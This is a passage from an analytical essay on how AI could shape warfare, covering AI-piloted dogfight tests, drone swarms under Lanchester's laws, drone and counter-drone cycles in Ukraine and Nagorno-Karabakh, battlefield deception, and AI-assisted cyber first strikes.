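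Shield AI, which bought Heron in 2021, makes a much stronger claim. Its president, Brandon Tseng, told The War Zone that its AI pilot wins 99.9% of engagements. Tseng was describing his own company's product, and he did not name the opponents or the rules. Even a modest program can win almost every fight against weak enough opponents.

Modern fighter pilots mostly expect to fight with missiles, often before they can see each other. Radar may detect an opponent late or lose track of it, and a pilot has to decide when to fire and when to turn away. In May and June 2025, the Swedish company Saab let Centaur, software from the German company Helsing, fly a Gripen E fighter in practice fights of this kind. On the third flight, the opponent was a real Gripen with a human crew. Centaur maneuvered the aircraft and signaled the safety pilot when to fire, but no one launched a real missile. Saab and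 Helsing called the flights a success but did not publish a kill ratio.

Uncrewed aircraft have fired real missiles in other tests. In November 2025, the Turkish company Baykar said that its jet-powered Kızılelma had shot down a target drone with a radar-guided missile. In December, Boeing and the Australian air force announced that an MQ-28 Ghost Bat had done the same with an American missile. Both tests involved a complete interception, but the targets could not fight back, so the results are poor evidence of how well the software would do against a pilot or other software.

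By early 2026, no air force had publicly reported a fight outside simulation between two full-size aircraft both flown by AI. In the closest American test, in December 2022, a real aircraft fought a simulated one. In 2023, Chinese researchers reported a real dogfight between two small drones, but a person on the ground flew one of them. Nobody outside the programs can yet say what kill ratio a better AI pilot would achieve against a slightly worse one in real air combat.

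### Uncrewed combat aircraft

The US Air Force is developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft, jet-powered drones that would fly alongside fighters with human pilots. The title of Moscioni (2025), *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen*, gives the usual view of their role. General Atomics' prototype first flew in August 2025 and Anduril's in October. The Air Force picked Shield AI, Heron's successor, to supply software for Anduril's aircraft, so the company is working on a possible combat aircraft as well as a test jet.

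Much of the appeal of these drones is their price. CSIS's *CCA Signals a New Era in AI-Driven Air Combat* quotes former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall's estimate of $25 million to $30 million per drone, about a tenth of the original estimate for the next piloted American fighter. The Air Force hopes to buy hundreds of them, perhaps thousands. Fortune (2024) reported that China's air force was on course to outnumber America's, and that American planners imagined sending swarms of uncrewed aircraft ahead to attack enemy air defenses.

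China displayed several types of uncrewed combat jet at its September 2025 parade. Two months later its air force released video of its GJ-11 stealth drone flying with a crewed J-20 fighter. Turkey's Kızılelma is closer to use than most rivals, judging by its missile test, though much of the public information about it comes from its maker, Baykar. Europe is further behind. Helsing unveiled the CA-1 Europa combat drone in September 2025 and planned to fly it in 2027, while Airbus was adapting the American XQ-58 Valkyrie drone for the German air force.

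### The square law

In 1916, the English engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out why numbers might matter especially in the air. Andrew Davies explains the reasoning in *Frederick Lanchester and why quantity has a quality all of its own*. If every aircraft can shoot at any enemy aircraft, a side that doubles its numbers does twice as much damage and spreads the enemy's fire over twice as many aircraft. The two effects multiply, so the force becomes four times as strong. Under this square law, a force's strength is the quality of each aircraft times the square of the number of aircraft.

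Suppose side A has A aircraft, each of which destroys *a* enemies a minute, and side B has B aircraft, each of which destroys *b*. Side A loses *b* × B aircraft a minute, and side B loses *a* × A. As a result, *a* × A² and *b* × B² both fall at a rate of 2*ab* × A × B. The difference between them never changes, so the side that starts with the larger figure wins.

If 20 aircraft meet 10 equally good ones, the difference is 400 − 100 = 300. The larger side wins with about 17 aircraft left, the square root of 300. If each of the 10 is twice as good, the difference is 400 − 200 = 200, and the larger side still wins with about 14 left.

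Burdette and six colleagues at RAND used this law in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026) to ask whether AI favors a few excellent weapons or many cheaper ones. Their historical example, as described in ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, is the German Me 262, the first jet fighter in service. It was about nine times as lethal as the propeller-driven American P-51D. Three P-51Ds for every jet would have been enough to cancel that advantage, because three squared is nine.

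In the modern example, 300 autonomous fighters meet 950 cheaper drones, and each fighter is again nine times as effective as a drone. The fighters' strength is 9 × 300² = 810,000, and the drones' is 950² = 902,500. The drones win with about 300 left, the square root of the 92,500 difference.

In that battle the fighters destroy about 650 drones, or just over two for each fighter lost. They would achieve a kill ratio of nine to one only while the numbers were equal. At 300 against 950, the ratio starts at 2.8 to 1 and falls as they lose aircraft. A ratio from one-on-one tests therefore overstates what the same aircraft would achieve when badly outnumbered.

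Under the same law, if 16–4 measured Heron's advantage correctly, Lockheed Martin could have canceled it by bringing twice as many aircraft. Shield AI's 99.9% would mean 999 wins for every defeat, and canceling that would take about 32 times as many aircraft, which few countries could manage. It is therefore very important to know who the opponents were.

According to ScienceBlog, the RAND team suspects that nine to one is about the best any side could achieve against a sophisticated opponent. But evidence from human pilots may be a poor guide to how far AI can go, and an earlier RAND study of a war over Taiwan gave the American F-22 an advantage of 27 to 1. Even then, an opponent could cancel that advantage with 5.2 times as many aircraft, because under the square law quality has to rise with the square of the opponent's numerical advantage to offset it.

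### When numbers count for less

Losses in the Battle of Britain, the Pacific air war and the Korean War do not fit the square law. Air forces in those wars gained no extra advantage from concentrating their aircraft. One likely reason is that large air battles broke up into small, separate fights in which most aircraft could not shoot at most of the enemy.

If the superior fighters could meet the drones one at a time, a linear law would apply, and each side's strength would be its quality times its numbers. Each fighter would destroy nine drones before the enemy shot it down, so it would take 2,700 drones to match 300 fighters. Against only 950 drones, the fighters would win, losing about 106 aircraft.

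The superior side could do even better by attacking one part of the enemy force at a time with all its aircraft, because the drones in this example win only if they can fight together. Suppose the 950 drones arrive in two groups of 475, too far apart to help each other. Even if the square law holds within each battle, the fighters would beat the first group with 255 aircraft left and the second with 200 left. If the drones came in ten groups of 95, the fighters would lose only about 17 aircraft in all.

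Stealth helps the superior side avoid fighting many drones at once. A fighter that can find a drone without being seen may shoot it down and leave before others can join in, which makes the battle more like a series of duels. But if hundreds of drones carry sensors and share what they detect, many may be able to target a fighter as soon as one detects it. That would bring the battle closer to the square law.

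Missile range has a similarly mixed effect. When both sides have long-range missiles, aircraft spread over a wide area can fire at the same target, so numbers matter more than they did with guns. When only one side has long-range missiles, its aircraft can shoot without facing return fire, and Lanchester's equations don't describe the battle until the other side gets close enough to shoot back.

A lead in AI could be worth more in coordinating aircraft than in flying each one. If 950 drones all fire at the nearest fighter, they waste most of their shots, so they need software that gives each one a different job. That software needs working radio links. If the fighters can jam those links, each drone may have to rely on its own sensors, and the linear law becomes more realistic. The fighters' software could also look for isolated groups of drones and concentrate fighters against them, much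 as Husain and Allen imagine in their account of hyperwar.

Missile combat may also need different mathematics. The US Army War College's *Drones and the Changing Character of War* discusses Hughes's salvo equations alongside Lanchester's laws. The naval analyst Wayne Hughes treated a missile battle as an exchange of bursts, in which each side can stop only some of the missiles coming at it. Suppose ten aircraft each launch two accurate missiles at ten others, and one hit destroys an aircraft. If each target can dodge or jam one missile, ten get through and may destroy the whole force. If better software raises that average to 1.5 missiles per target, only five get through, and at an average of two, none do.

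A moderate AI lead could be worth a great deal near such a threshold, but better attacking software could take the advantage away. Both sides could also lose most of their aircraft in one exchange, because missiles may still hit after the enemy has destroyed the aircraft that launched them.

### What the aircraft cost

A country can use greater numbers to offset better quality only if it can afford them. ScienceBlog reports RAND's estimate that a crewed Chinese J-20 would cost 4.7 times as much as a drone similar to the XQ-58. The table applies that ratio to the example and shows how many drones would match 300 fighters that are each nine times as good as a drone. Its middle row uses an exponent of 1.5, halfway between the exponents of the two laws.

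| How much numbers count | Drones needed to match 300 fighters | Cost of the drones compared with the fighters |
|---|---|---|
| Square law | 900 | 64% |
| Halfway (exponent of 1.5) | about 1,300 | 92% |
| Linear law | 2,700 | 191% |

Drones are a better buy than fighters if the exponent is above about 1.4. The same money would buy 1,410 drones or 300 fighters. To match the drones, each fighter would need to be 22 times as effective as a drone under the square law, but only 4.7 times as effective under the linear law.

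RAND's ratio compares the price of a crewed aircraft with that of an uncrewed one, but the superior fighters in its example are also uncrewed. The price difference between two uncrewed aircraft could be smaller or larger. The ratio also appears lower at American prices, since an F-35 costs about $80 million, roughly three times Kendall's estimate for a Collaborative Combat Aircraft. At three to one, 900 drones would cost as much as the 300 fighters, so they would save nothing even under the square law.

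These comparisons assume that a cheap drone can do the job. It may lack the range to reach the battle or the radar to use a long-range missile. Militaries can also raise the price by demanding better equipment on every drone, which the RAND team warns against.

The drone side in the example wins but loses about 650 of its 950 aircraft. Few governments would accept a plan that lost 650 pilots, and training replacements would take years. AI removes the need for pilots, so engineers can also leave out ejection seats and life support, and an air force could store the aircraft for years as it stores missiles. Better AI can thus strengthen the side with worse aircraft, if its software is good enough to fly them together.

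Burdette and colleagues conclude that the US military should use AI to support larger numbers of weapons, along with deception, decentralized command and resilience to cyberattack. Their argument is strongest for battles in which many aircraft can shoot at once. The 950-drone example assumes the square law, and the historical losses give some reason to doubt that law.

### Bases, fuel and missiles

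Aircraft on the ground do not count in either law. The earlier RAND study estimated how many flights each side could make over Taiwan. American and Taiwanese aircraft had an average advantage of 4.7 to 1 in quality. But Chinese missiles would damage or close many of their bases, and on the first day China's air force would fly 3.7 times as many missions as the United States and Taiwan together. Davies notes that China won many of the simulated wars.

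Here, too, the choice of law reverses the result. Under the square law, China's numbers count for 3.7² = 13.7, which is more than 4.7, so China has the advantage. Under the linear law they count for only 3.7, so the American side has it.

If damaged runways keep half of a fleet on the ground, the fleet loses three-quarters of its strength under the square law. Each remaining aircraft would have to be four times as good to make up for it. A better AI pilot is unlikely to make that much difference, but spare runways, repair crews or drones that can take off without a runway might.

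*No Dominant Strategy*, from the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, studies this problem for American combat drones during a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in the early to mid-2030s. It compares 15 ways of basing the drones, using a list of 25 possible sites, and estimates how many flights each would allow. It also considers a $13 billion purchase, which would buy about 430 to 520 drones at Kendall's prices. Fewer would be over Taiwan at any moment, because some would be traveling, refueling or under repair.

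Missile stocks set another limit. Suppose each of the 300 superior fighters carries six missiles and half of them hit. Even if no drones shot back, the fighters could destroy only 900 of the 950 drones on one flight. To reach the 2,700 kills that the linear law allows, they would have to land and rearm at least twice. Even cheap, unarmed drones could make them use up missiles.

The Me 262's combat record is a useful check on RAND's historical example. By 1945, Germany was short of fuel and trained pilots, and American fighters often attacked the jets as they took off or landed. So the P-51s did not have to rely only on bringing three aircraft to every fight.

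Because software is easy to copy, an upgrade to an AI pilot could improve a whole air force within days, although an error could spread just as quickly. Tseng calls such rapid improvement "fleet learning" and presents it as a reason to buy Shield AI's software.

An air force cannot copy its aircraft in the same way. Peter Layton, a visiting fellow at the Griffith Asia Institute, discusses the possibility that American factories would replace losses too slowly in a war with China, shrinking the American technological advantage as the war went on. Suppose a fleet of 300 aircraft loses ten a week and receives two new ones. After 13 weeks it has 196 left and, under the square law, has lost 57% of its strength, even if its software is as good as on the first day.

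## Ask what happens when both sides have the technology

American and Chinese AI models are only months apart, so a war between the two countries would probably begin with similar software on both sides. Many analysts expect such a war to be long. They think each side would copy or counter the other's advances before anyone could use them to win, and that neither government could prove to its opponent that the opponent was bound to lose.

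### Why equal technology may lengthen a war

Suppose a new kind of drone lets an army advance 3 km a week until its enemy finds an answer after eight weeks. The army gains 24 km, which is 12% of the 200 km it must advance to win the war. Now suppose the two sides compete in a series of these eight-week rounds. The winner of each round advances 24 km, and the side with better engineers wins 60% of the rounds. That side gains an average of 4.8 km per round, so it needs about 42 rounds, or more than six years, to win the war.

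In the AlphaDogfight Trials, a slightly better program could win most of its fights because its opponent had no time to adjust before a fight ended. A country at war usually does have time to adjust, unless its enemy moves very fast. In the example, an army that could advance 30 km a week would cover 240 km in the eight weeks before the other side could respond, and would win in the first round.

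Erik Davis, writing for the US Army War College, compares this competition to the Red Queen's race in *Through the Looking-Glass*, where you have to run as fast as you can to stay in the same place. When armies settle on a doctrine built around a successful weapon, an enemy gains by finding a new way to fight, and the race starts again.

War also seems to make countries copy new weapons faster. *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816-2023* (Hariri and Wingender, 2025) records when each country adopted 29 kinds of weapon, from the flintlock musket to the armed drone. Countries at war within ten years of a weapon's invention adopted it about two and a half years sooner than they otherwise would have. Countries also adopted a weapon about three years sooner if a neighbor had adopted it.

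The breech-loading rifle is one example. It fired three to five times as fast as a muzzle-loader, and a soldier could reload it lying down. Prussia pioneered it, and at first only a few Prussian allies followed. Prussia's lead lasted long enough to help it win short wars against Denmark in 1864 and Austria in 1866. Those wars persuaded other states to adopt the rifle, and by 1870 only a few were still without one.

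Evenly matched sides also find it harder to agree on who would win. Each battle is evidence about the two armies, so fighting should gradually settle the question, but a new weapon makes the earlier battles a poorer guide. A government that is losing in March can reasonably hope that drones arriving in June will change the result.

### What the statistics say

Bennett and Stam (1996), in *The Duration of Interstate Wars, 1816–1985*, tested how the balance of forces, the terrain, and each side's strategy and kind of government affect how long wars last. They used hazard analysis, which estimates the chance that a war still in progress will end in the next period. A war with a 10% chance of ending each month lasts ten months on average, and one with a 5% chance lasts 20.

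Wars between evenly matched opponents lasted longer, and military conditions such as strategy and terrain affected a war's length more than the type of government did. Strategic surprise had little effect on how long a war lasted, which counts against the expectation that an opening blow will settle one. After Bennett and Stam accounted for the other conditions, a war in its third year was about as likely to end in the next month as a war in its third month.

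Bennett and Stam's model cannot predict very precisely how long a particular war will last. *Revisiting predictions of war duration* later corrected errors in the accuracy figures they had reported, though the model still predicted better than a simple guess. The model also measured forces mainly by size and resources. Parity in AI is different, because two armies with equally good software may be very unequal in everything else.

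Slantchev (2004), in *How Initiators End Their Wars*, examined 104 interstate wars between 1816 and 1991 and found support for the argument about information. Greater uncertainty made wars longer, and countries that started wars tended to do worse the longer the fighting lasted. What governments learned during the fighting influenced the result more than what they knew beforehand. Strong attackers were also slower to revise their expectations. A country that went to war because it trusted its AI might therefore be slow to accept that the AI had not given it the expected advantage.

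Two studies appear to disagree about how much better technology helps win wars. Biddle, in *Military Power*, found that technological superiority was only weakly related to who won battles and wars. In land wars between 1956 and 1992, opponents were on average less than three years apart in technology. Hariri and Wingender found a strong relationship in 103 interstate wars since 1816. Countries that attacked with more advanced weapons than their target won 89% of the time, counting a draw as half a win, while those that attacked with less advanced weapons won 50%. This 39-point difference fell to 29 points when Hariri and Wingender also accounted for population, industry and military spending.

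Biddle's three-year average may explain part of the disagreement. If most opponents have nearly equal weapons, the data contain few large leads, and their effect is hard to measure. The longer period includes more uneven wars. States with badly outdated equipment may also avoid fighting, so a study of wars leaves them out. Biddle's figure therefore shows that 20-year leads were unusual among states that fought each other, not that such leads are worthless. The gap between American and Chinese models is smaller still.

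Equal weapons do not guarantee a long war either. When France and Prussia went to war in 1870, the French infantry's breech-loading rifle had a longer range than the Prussian one. But Prussia and its allies had better artillery and organization, and within seven weeks they captured the French emperor and one of his main armies. France fought on until January 1871 but never recovered from those first defeats.

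### One cycle of drone warfare in Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 is the best evidence so far of what happens when two large armies both have drones and, increasingly, AI. The front has moved quickly at times, as in September 2022, when Ukraine broke through thinly held Russian lines near Kharkiv and recovered thousands of square kilometers within weeks. After that, both sides built deep defenses and competed in drones along a front that was already moving slowly.

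It began with cheap quadcopters that a pilot steers by radio while watching live video through goggles. By 2023 both armies were flying large numbers of these first-person-view drones, loaded with explosives, into vehicles and trenches. Davis calculates that the price of one American Javelin anti-tank missile would buy more than 130 such drones. If only one in ten hits, that is still 13 hits. A pilot several kilometers away could send six drones at an approaching tank, one after another, before the tank came close enough to fire back.

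Scharre (2024), in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, described a weakness of these drones after visiting Ukraine. People fly most of them remotely, so a drone that loses its link to the pilot is useless. Both armies therefore put jammers on vehicles and in trenches. Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, reported in February 2025 that 60% to 80% of Ukrainian first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets. The causes included jamming, pilot error, bad weather and technical faults.

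Jamming also worked against much more expensive weapons. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute told Congress in 2024 that the Excalibur, a satellite-guided American artillery shell that took years to develop, hit its target 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it. Six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jammers, it hit 6% of the time.

Drone makers first responded by changing radio frequencies, and the jammers switched to the new ones. In 2024 Russia began to use drones that trail a thin glass fiber from a spool. The video and the pilot's commands travel through the fiber, so an enemy has no radio signal to jam. Ukraine had many of its own by the following year. The spool adds weight, the fiber can snag or break, and the drone can fly no farther than the fiber reaches. Soldiers defended against these drones with nets over supply roads, shotguns, and attacks on the pilots.

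AI offered another way around the jammers. The pilot still chooses a target on the screen, but software then locks onto its image and steers the drone over the last few hundred meters, where jamming is often strongest. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in March 2025 that such software could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. An increase from 15% to 75% would have the same effect as building five times as many drones.

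Smoke can break the lock by hiding the target, and camouflage or a decoy can keep the pilot from choosing the right target. A metal cage or a net stops a drone no matter how it steers. Both sides also began to send interceptor drones against enemy drones, which started another competition to detect and catch the other side's drones and to keep their own from being caught.

| Change | In wide use from about | Problem it solved | Main answers |
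|---|---|---|---|
| Radio-controlled drones | 2023 | Missiles and shells were scarce and expensive | Jamming |
| Fiber-optic drones | Late 2024 | Jammers cut the radio link | Nets, gunfire, attacks on pilots |
| AI guidance over the last stretch | 2025, unevenly | Jamming near the target, without the need for a fiber | Smoke, camouflage, decoys, cages, interceptors |

New hardware therefore took roughly a year to spread, while changes to frequencies and software took weeks. Older drones stayed in use alongside the new ones because a countermeasure to one kind did not always work in every place or against every target.

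Neither side's drones restored rapid movement. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Russia gained roughly 9,000 square kilometers, about 1.5% of Ukraine, in 2024 and 2025 combined. Spread evenly over a front of more than 600 miles, that is about 13 meters a day. Drone output was no longer the obstacle, since Davis estimates that Ukraine can afford to build four million drones a year, which is almost 11,000 a day, or 18 for every mile of front.

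### What AI contributed to the stalemate

Justin Bronk (2025) writes in *America's Drone Delusion* that small drones caused up to 70% of the casualties in some parts of the front. People were steering most of the drones, so AI should not be credited with those casualties. Software helped by picking out vehicles in drone video, and Ukrainian developers had millions of hours of film to train it on. But Davis notes that most of this analysis ran on computers on the ground. A small drone could carry a powerful Nvidia H100 chip and a spare battery, but the battery would run the chip for only about ten seconds.

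The timing is also wrong for an explanation based on AI. AI guidance was not yet common in the summer of 2023, when Ukraine's large offensive failed in dense minefields covered by Russian artillery, helicopters and drones. Bronk, an airpower specialist at RUSI, points to early losses among both armies' best units, which left neither side able to carry out large attacks combining tanks, infantry and artillery after mid-2023. Neither air force controlled the sky, so neither army could rely on aircraft to break the other's defenses. Instead, small groups of infantry had to find their way through minefields toward fixed positions.

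Cheap drones did well under those conditions and helped preserve them. A mine stops a vehicle, artillery keeps its crew from getting out, and a drone destroys it. The loss is recorded as a drone kill, though the drone might have missed a vehicle that could keep moving. Drones also made it dangerous to gather troops for an attack. Davis argues that attackers now have to stay dispersed on the way to an objective, come together briefly to take it, and scatter again. On the best reading of the evidence, mines, artillery and lost units created the stalemate, cheap drones deepened it, and AI had so far made some of the drones more accurate.

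Bronk doubts that much of this would apply to a war between the United States and China. Many Western drones that companies advertised as revolutionary failed in Ukraine because of jamming and harsh weather. China leads in small drones but has been prioritizing crewed aircraft, large warships and advanced missiles, and Bronk expects aircraft and ships to decide a war in the Pacific. Fleets cannot dig trenches or lay a continuous belt of mines across an ocean. Losing a few important ships could decide the war sooner than anything that has happened in eastern Ukraine.

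But a country that loses its best ships may keep fighting with what it has left. Christian Brose, the president of the American weapons company Anduril, told the Hoover Institution (2026) that the United States had designed its missiles for short wars and should expect long ones. Spending on one air-launched cruise missile, the JASSM, doubled between 2016 and 2026, but production rose by only 14%. Anduril sells the cheap, easily built weapons that Brose recommends, but the figures support his complaint. If neither side could quickly replace its most advanced missiles, both might use them up in the first weeks and then fight on with simpler ones.

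### Nagorno-Karabakh, where one side had no answer

The war over Nagorno-Karabakh, a region inside Azerbaijan that ethnic Armenians had controlled since the early 1990s, went very differently from the war in Ukraine. On September 27, 2020, Azerbaijan attacked with Turkish TB2 drones, which carry small guided missiles, and Israeli loitering munitions, which circle over an area and dive onto a target. It also flew old, uncrewed An-2 biplanes toward the Armenian lines. When air-defense units turned on their radars or opened fire, they revealed their positions, and the drones attacked them.

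Most Armenian air defenses were old Soviet models that could not reliably detect or hit a TB2. Armenian forces lost more than 200 tanks, and drones attacked reinforcements and supplies well behind the front. In early November, Azerbaijani infantry took the hilltop town of Shusha, which overlooks the region's capital. A ceasefire on November 10 ended the war after 44 days and gave Azerbaijan most of what it wanted.

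Armenia and its allies in Karabakh did not complete even one round of the cycle that Ukraine and Russia repeated for years. They had little time, and Azerbaijan's defense budget was more than three times Armenia's. Azerbaijan's TB2 drones defeated outdated air defenses, but people flew them, and AI played a small part in the victory. Azerbaijan still lost about 2,900 soldiers and needed close combat in the mountains to achieve what the drones could not.

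The TB2's success depended heavily on the opponent. Ukraine used it to destroy Russian vehicles in the first weeks of the 2022 invasion, when Russian air defenses were badly organized. Once Russia had set up its radars, missiles and jammers properly, the slow TB2 became too easy to shoot down, and Ukraine largely stopped using it for attacks near the front.

In September 2023, Azerbaijan attacked the part of Karabakh that Armenians still held, and the local forces agreed to disband after about 24 hours. This is probably the closest any recent war has come to being decided by the opening attack. But the local forces had lived through defeat in 2020 and nine months of blockade, and neither Armenia nor the Russian peacekeepers defended them. Azerbaijan did not need a new technological surprise because the outcome was already clear.

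### Hiding from better sensors

If AI could find every tank, launcher and command post, an army could not protect itself by adapting as Russia and Ukraine did. Biddle accepts this. Since 1918, competent armies have survived modern firepower through cover, concealment and dispersion, and he thinks only a weapon that reliably found and destroyed targets in any terrain would make those methods obsolete. Burdette and colleagues at RAND examined whether AI will come close, which is one of their four questions and which they call "hiding versus finding".

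They see two limits on finding. One is that sensors cannot detect some facts. A satellite can photograph a truck but not an order that a general has not yet given, and more computing cannot recover information that the sensors never collected.

The other limit is the difficulty of combining data. Suppose a satellite, a radar aircraft and a listening post each report ten vehicles in the same area, and an analyst has to work out which reports describe the same vehicle. There are about 3.6 million ways to match the first two lists, and adding the third raises the number to about 13 trillion. Good methods exist for matching two lists, but no known method for three or more is always both fast and exact, although approximate methods often work well. An enemy can make the problem harder by moving vehicles close together, switching radios on and off, or adding false reports.

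An army can offset improvements in the enemy's targeting software by adding decoys. Suppose it has ten real missile launchers and 90 decoys, and the enemy's software classifies each object correctly 90% of the time. The software will pick out nine real launchers and nine decoys as targets, so half the missiles fired at them will be wasted. If the software improves to 99%, nearly all its targets will be real. But if the army then increases its decoys tenfold, to 900, the software will again mistake nine of them for launchers, and about half the missiles will be wasted. Whether the extra decoys are worth buying depends on how much it costs to make one that resembles a launcher on cameras, radar and heat sensors at once.

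AI can also plan the deception. Geist, who later worked on the RAND report with Burdette, discussed this with Blumenthal in *Military Deception*, a 2019 article in War on the Rocks. They argued that technologies of misdirection were defeating the old American hope of seeing everything on the battlefield, and imagined "fog of war machines", programs that work out which false signals would most confuse an enemy. Software needs genuine examples to detect fakes, so an army could add signs of forgery to its real radio traffic and cause the enemy's software to reject real messages along with fake ones.

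The war in Ukraine gives some support to both hiders and finders. Drones and satellites made it very hard to assemble a large force unnoticed. Davis expects this to last, though he thinks weather, jamming and deception will keep the battlefield from becoming fully transparent. Yet in August 2024 Ukraine surprised Russia by sending several brigades across the border into the Kursk region. They took around 1,000 square kilometers within weeks, and Russia recovered almost all of it by the following spring. The surprise did not shorten the war, which is broadly what Bennett and Stam's results would suggest.

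Attackers can hide too, so better hiding does not automatically favor the defender. But it does make it less likely that one side can find and destroy everything important at the start. New America's *The Future of Deception in War* (2025) links a trend toward longer conventional wars to new deception tools and a faster contest to adapt.

### Why AI may need more human judgment

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, reach a similar conclusion by asking what AI replaces. They argue that AI supplies prediction, which means using available data to fill in missing information. A commander also needs judgment, which means choosing goals and deciding how bad each possible mistake would be. If software estimates an 80% chance that a truck is carrying ammunition and a 20% chance that it is carrying refugees, someone still has to decide whether those odds justify firing.

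As prediction becomes easier, good data and clear judgment become more valuable. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to do best where an army has both, as in much of supply and maintenance. Where the data are good but the aims are hard to specify, people and machines have to work together. The risk is greatest when an army's aims seem clear but its data are poor, because the software may repeat the same mistake many times before anyone notices. Combat tends to produce poor data, since enemies hide, lie and behave differently than they did in peacetime.

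Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that armies that adopt AI will become more complicated, because they will need more people to manage data and decide what the machines should do. They also expect enemies to attack those data and try to confuse the people who exercise judgment. The result would be friction and uncertainty instead of quick robotic victories. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay 2020) already made the same argument in its subtitle, which describes human judgment as both a strength and a liability.

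Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument is strongest for decisions about a whole campaign, such as whether to risk a wider war to save a city. It is weaker for missile interception, where a commander can set the rules in advance and has no time to intervene. AI systems have also become far better since 2022 at planning and at interpreting unclear instructions, so they may take over some of the work that Goldfarb and Lindsay assign to staff officers, though someone would still need to tell them what the war is for. This problem slows both armies if neither has solved it, but if only one has, the other may face the kind of quick defeat that Goldfarb and Lindsay consider unlikely.

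### How parity could prevent a war or suddenly end

The prospect of a long war can also keep the peace. As in the earlier bargaining example, suppose two countries' estimates of who would win differ by 25 points. They may fight if both expect a short war that costs each side 10, because the combined cost of 20 is smaller than their disagreement. If both expect years of attrition that cost each side 30, the combined cost of 60 is larger than their disagreement, and both would prefer some deal to fighting.

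This works only if leaders foresee the long war. Many European leaders in 1914 hoped for a short one, and in 2022 Russia planned to seize Kyiv within days. Ukraine's resistance may have taught other governments to be more careful. But a government that believed its AI was much better than its rival's could decide the lesson did not apply to it.

The historical evidence is mixed on whether stronger defenses bring peace. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013), Fearon finds that the long peace between major powers in the nuclear age fits the theory that wars become rarer when conquest is hard. But war in Europe was less frequent in periods when attackers had the advantage. Strong defenses may make an attacker more willing to gamble, because a failed offensive is likely to end in a stalemate instead of a defeat at home.

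Parity can also end during a war. In November 2023 Ukraine's commander, Valerii Zaluzhnyi, compared the front to the First World War and said that breaking the deadlock would take an invention as important as gunpowder. Hariri and Wingender found that a country that adopted more new weapons than its opponent during a war was more likely to win, even after accounting for which side started ahead. This may be partly because a country that is already winning can find it easier to buy and build new weapons.

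The breakthrough can be in tactics rather than weapons. In March 1918, after more than three years of trench warfare, the German army broke through the British lines with few tanks and only a limited advantage in numbers. Biddle credits new tactics, in which small groups of infantry advanced under cover while artillery forced the defenders to take shelter. The British defenses were also too shallow. Germany could not exploit the gap before Allied reserves arrived, and it lost the war that November.

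A software breakthrough could spread through an army much faster than tanks did. Britain had only 49 tanks for the first tank attack in September 1916, so Germany had time to prepare before they appeared in large numbers. An army with a million drones already in service could keep a new program secret, install it on all of them overnight and use it along the whole front the next morning. The enemy might still find a countermeasure within six weeks, as Russia did against Excalibur, but by then the front might have moved too far for it to matter.

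## Check whether a first blow could disarm the other side

An army that could install a software breakthrough overnight might want to use it in the first hours of a war, before the enemy could adapt. The attack would decide the war at once only if it left the enemy unable to fight back. Against a great power, that would mean shutting down its forces through their computer networks, destroying its nuclear weapons, or both. Even a cyberattack that stopped every tank and aircraft would leave the attacker's cities in danger if the enemy could still launch a few nuclear missiles.

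### Cyberattack as an offset

*Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025) is testimony that a RAND vice president gave to a US Senate subcommittee in March 2025. The first problem it describes for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks, is a "wonder weapon". Mitre's example is AI so good at finding and exploiting flaws in an enemy's cyber defenses that it allows a "splendid first cyber strike". The phrase comes from nuclear strategy, where a splendid first strike destroys all the enemy's nuclear weapons. Mitre's cyber strike would keep the enemy from retaliating with a cyberattack but might leave its missiles untouched.

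Mitre asked the senators to imagine an AI lab that could produce the equivalent of a million programmers as good as today's best 1%. Both sides could use such programmers, so the military effect would depend on how fast the attacker found flaws and how fast the defender repaired them. If an attacker found 1,000 useful flaws a month in an enemy's military software and the enemy repaired 400 of them, the attacker would have 7,200 unrepaired flaws after a year and could exploit many of them on the same day. If the enemy repaired all 1,000 each month, the attacker could never build up a stock.

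Cyber weapons are a natural offset because they do not require a large army, but weaker states can use them too. Lohn (2025) notes in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that a small, less advanced country may be able to threaten an advanced country's many digital targets. Forces that depend heavily on AI and networks have more to lose from a cyberattack, so the side with the AI lead could also be more vulnerable.

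### Access, reliability and lasting damage

Lohn reviewed nine arguments that cyberspace favors attackers and nine that it favors defenders, and found no single answer to which side AI would help. Attackers can choose when to strike, and they may need to get in only once. Defenders design their own networks and can monitor them. One way in may be enough for a spy, but a disarming attack would have to succeed almost everywhere at once, so the attacker would lose much of its usual advantage.

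The attacker also has to reach the networks that matter. In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that countries could respond to better cyber weapons by isolating their nuclear command systems more strictly. Malware can still get into isolated systems, as Stuxnet did around 2010 when it damaged uranium centrifuges at an Iranian plant with no direct connection to the internet. But Iran replaced the damaged machines and kept enriching uranium.

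No attacker can rehearse on the enemy's real networks. If one of the attacker's own systems failed, its commanders would have to guess whether the cause was sabotage or an ordinary fault. Fearon thinks this uncertainty should make leaders less confident about starting any complex operation, and could be a mild force for peace if both sides were about equally exposed.

The effects may also wear off quickly. About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a cyberattack that Western governments blamed on Russia disabled thousands of satellite modems, including some that Ukraine's military relied on. Ukraine found other ways to communicate and kept fighting. Lohn sees the limited role of cyberattacks in that war as some evidence that they help attackers less than people once believed.

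A temporary failure could still decide a battle if the attacker immediately followed it with troops and missiles. Fearon accepts that a country would gain a great deal if it could clear every intruder from its own networks and shut down the enemy's command systems at the same time. He does not know whether this is realistic, or whether anyone could do it without the enemy noticing in advance.

### Finding flaws faster than anyone repairs them

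AI has quickly become good at finding software flaws. On one academic test, the share that language models found rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

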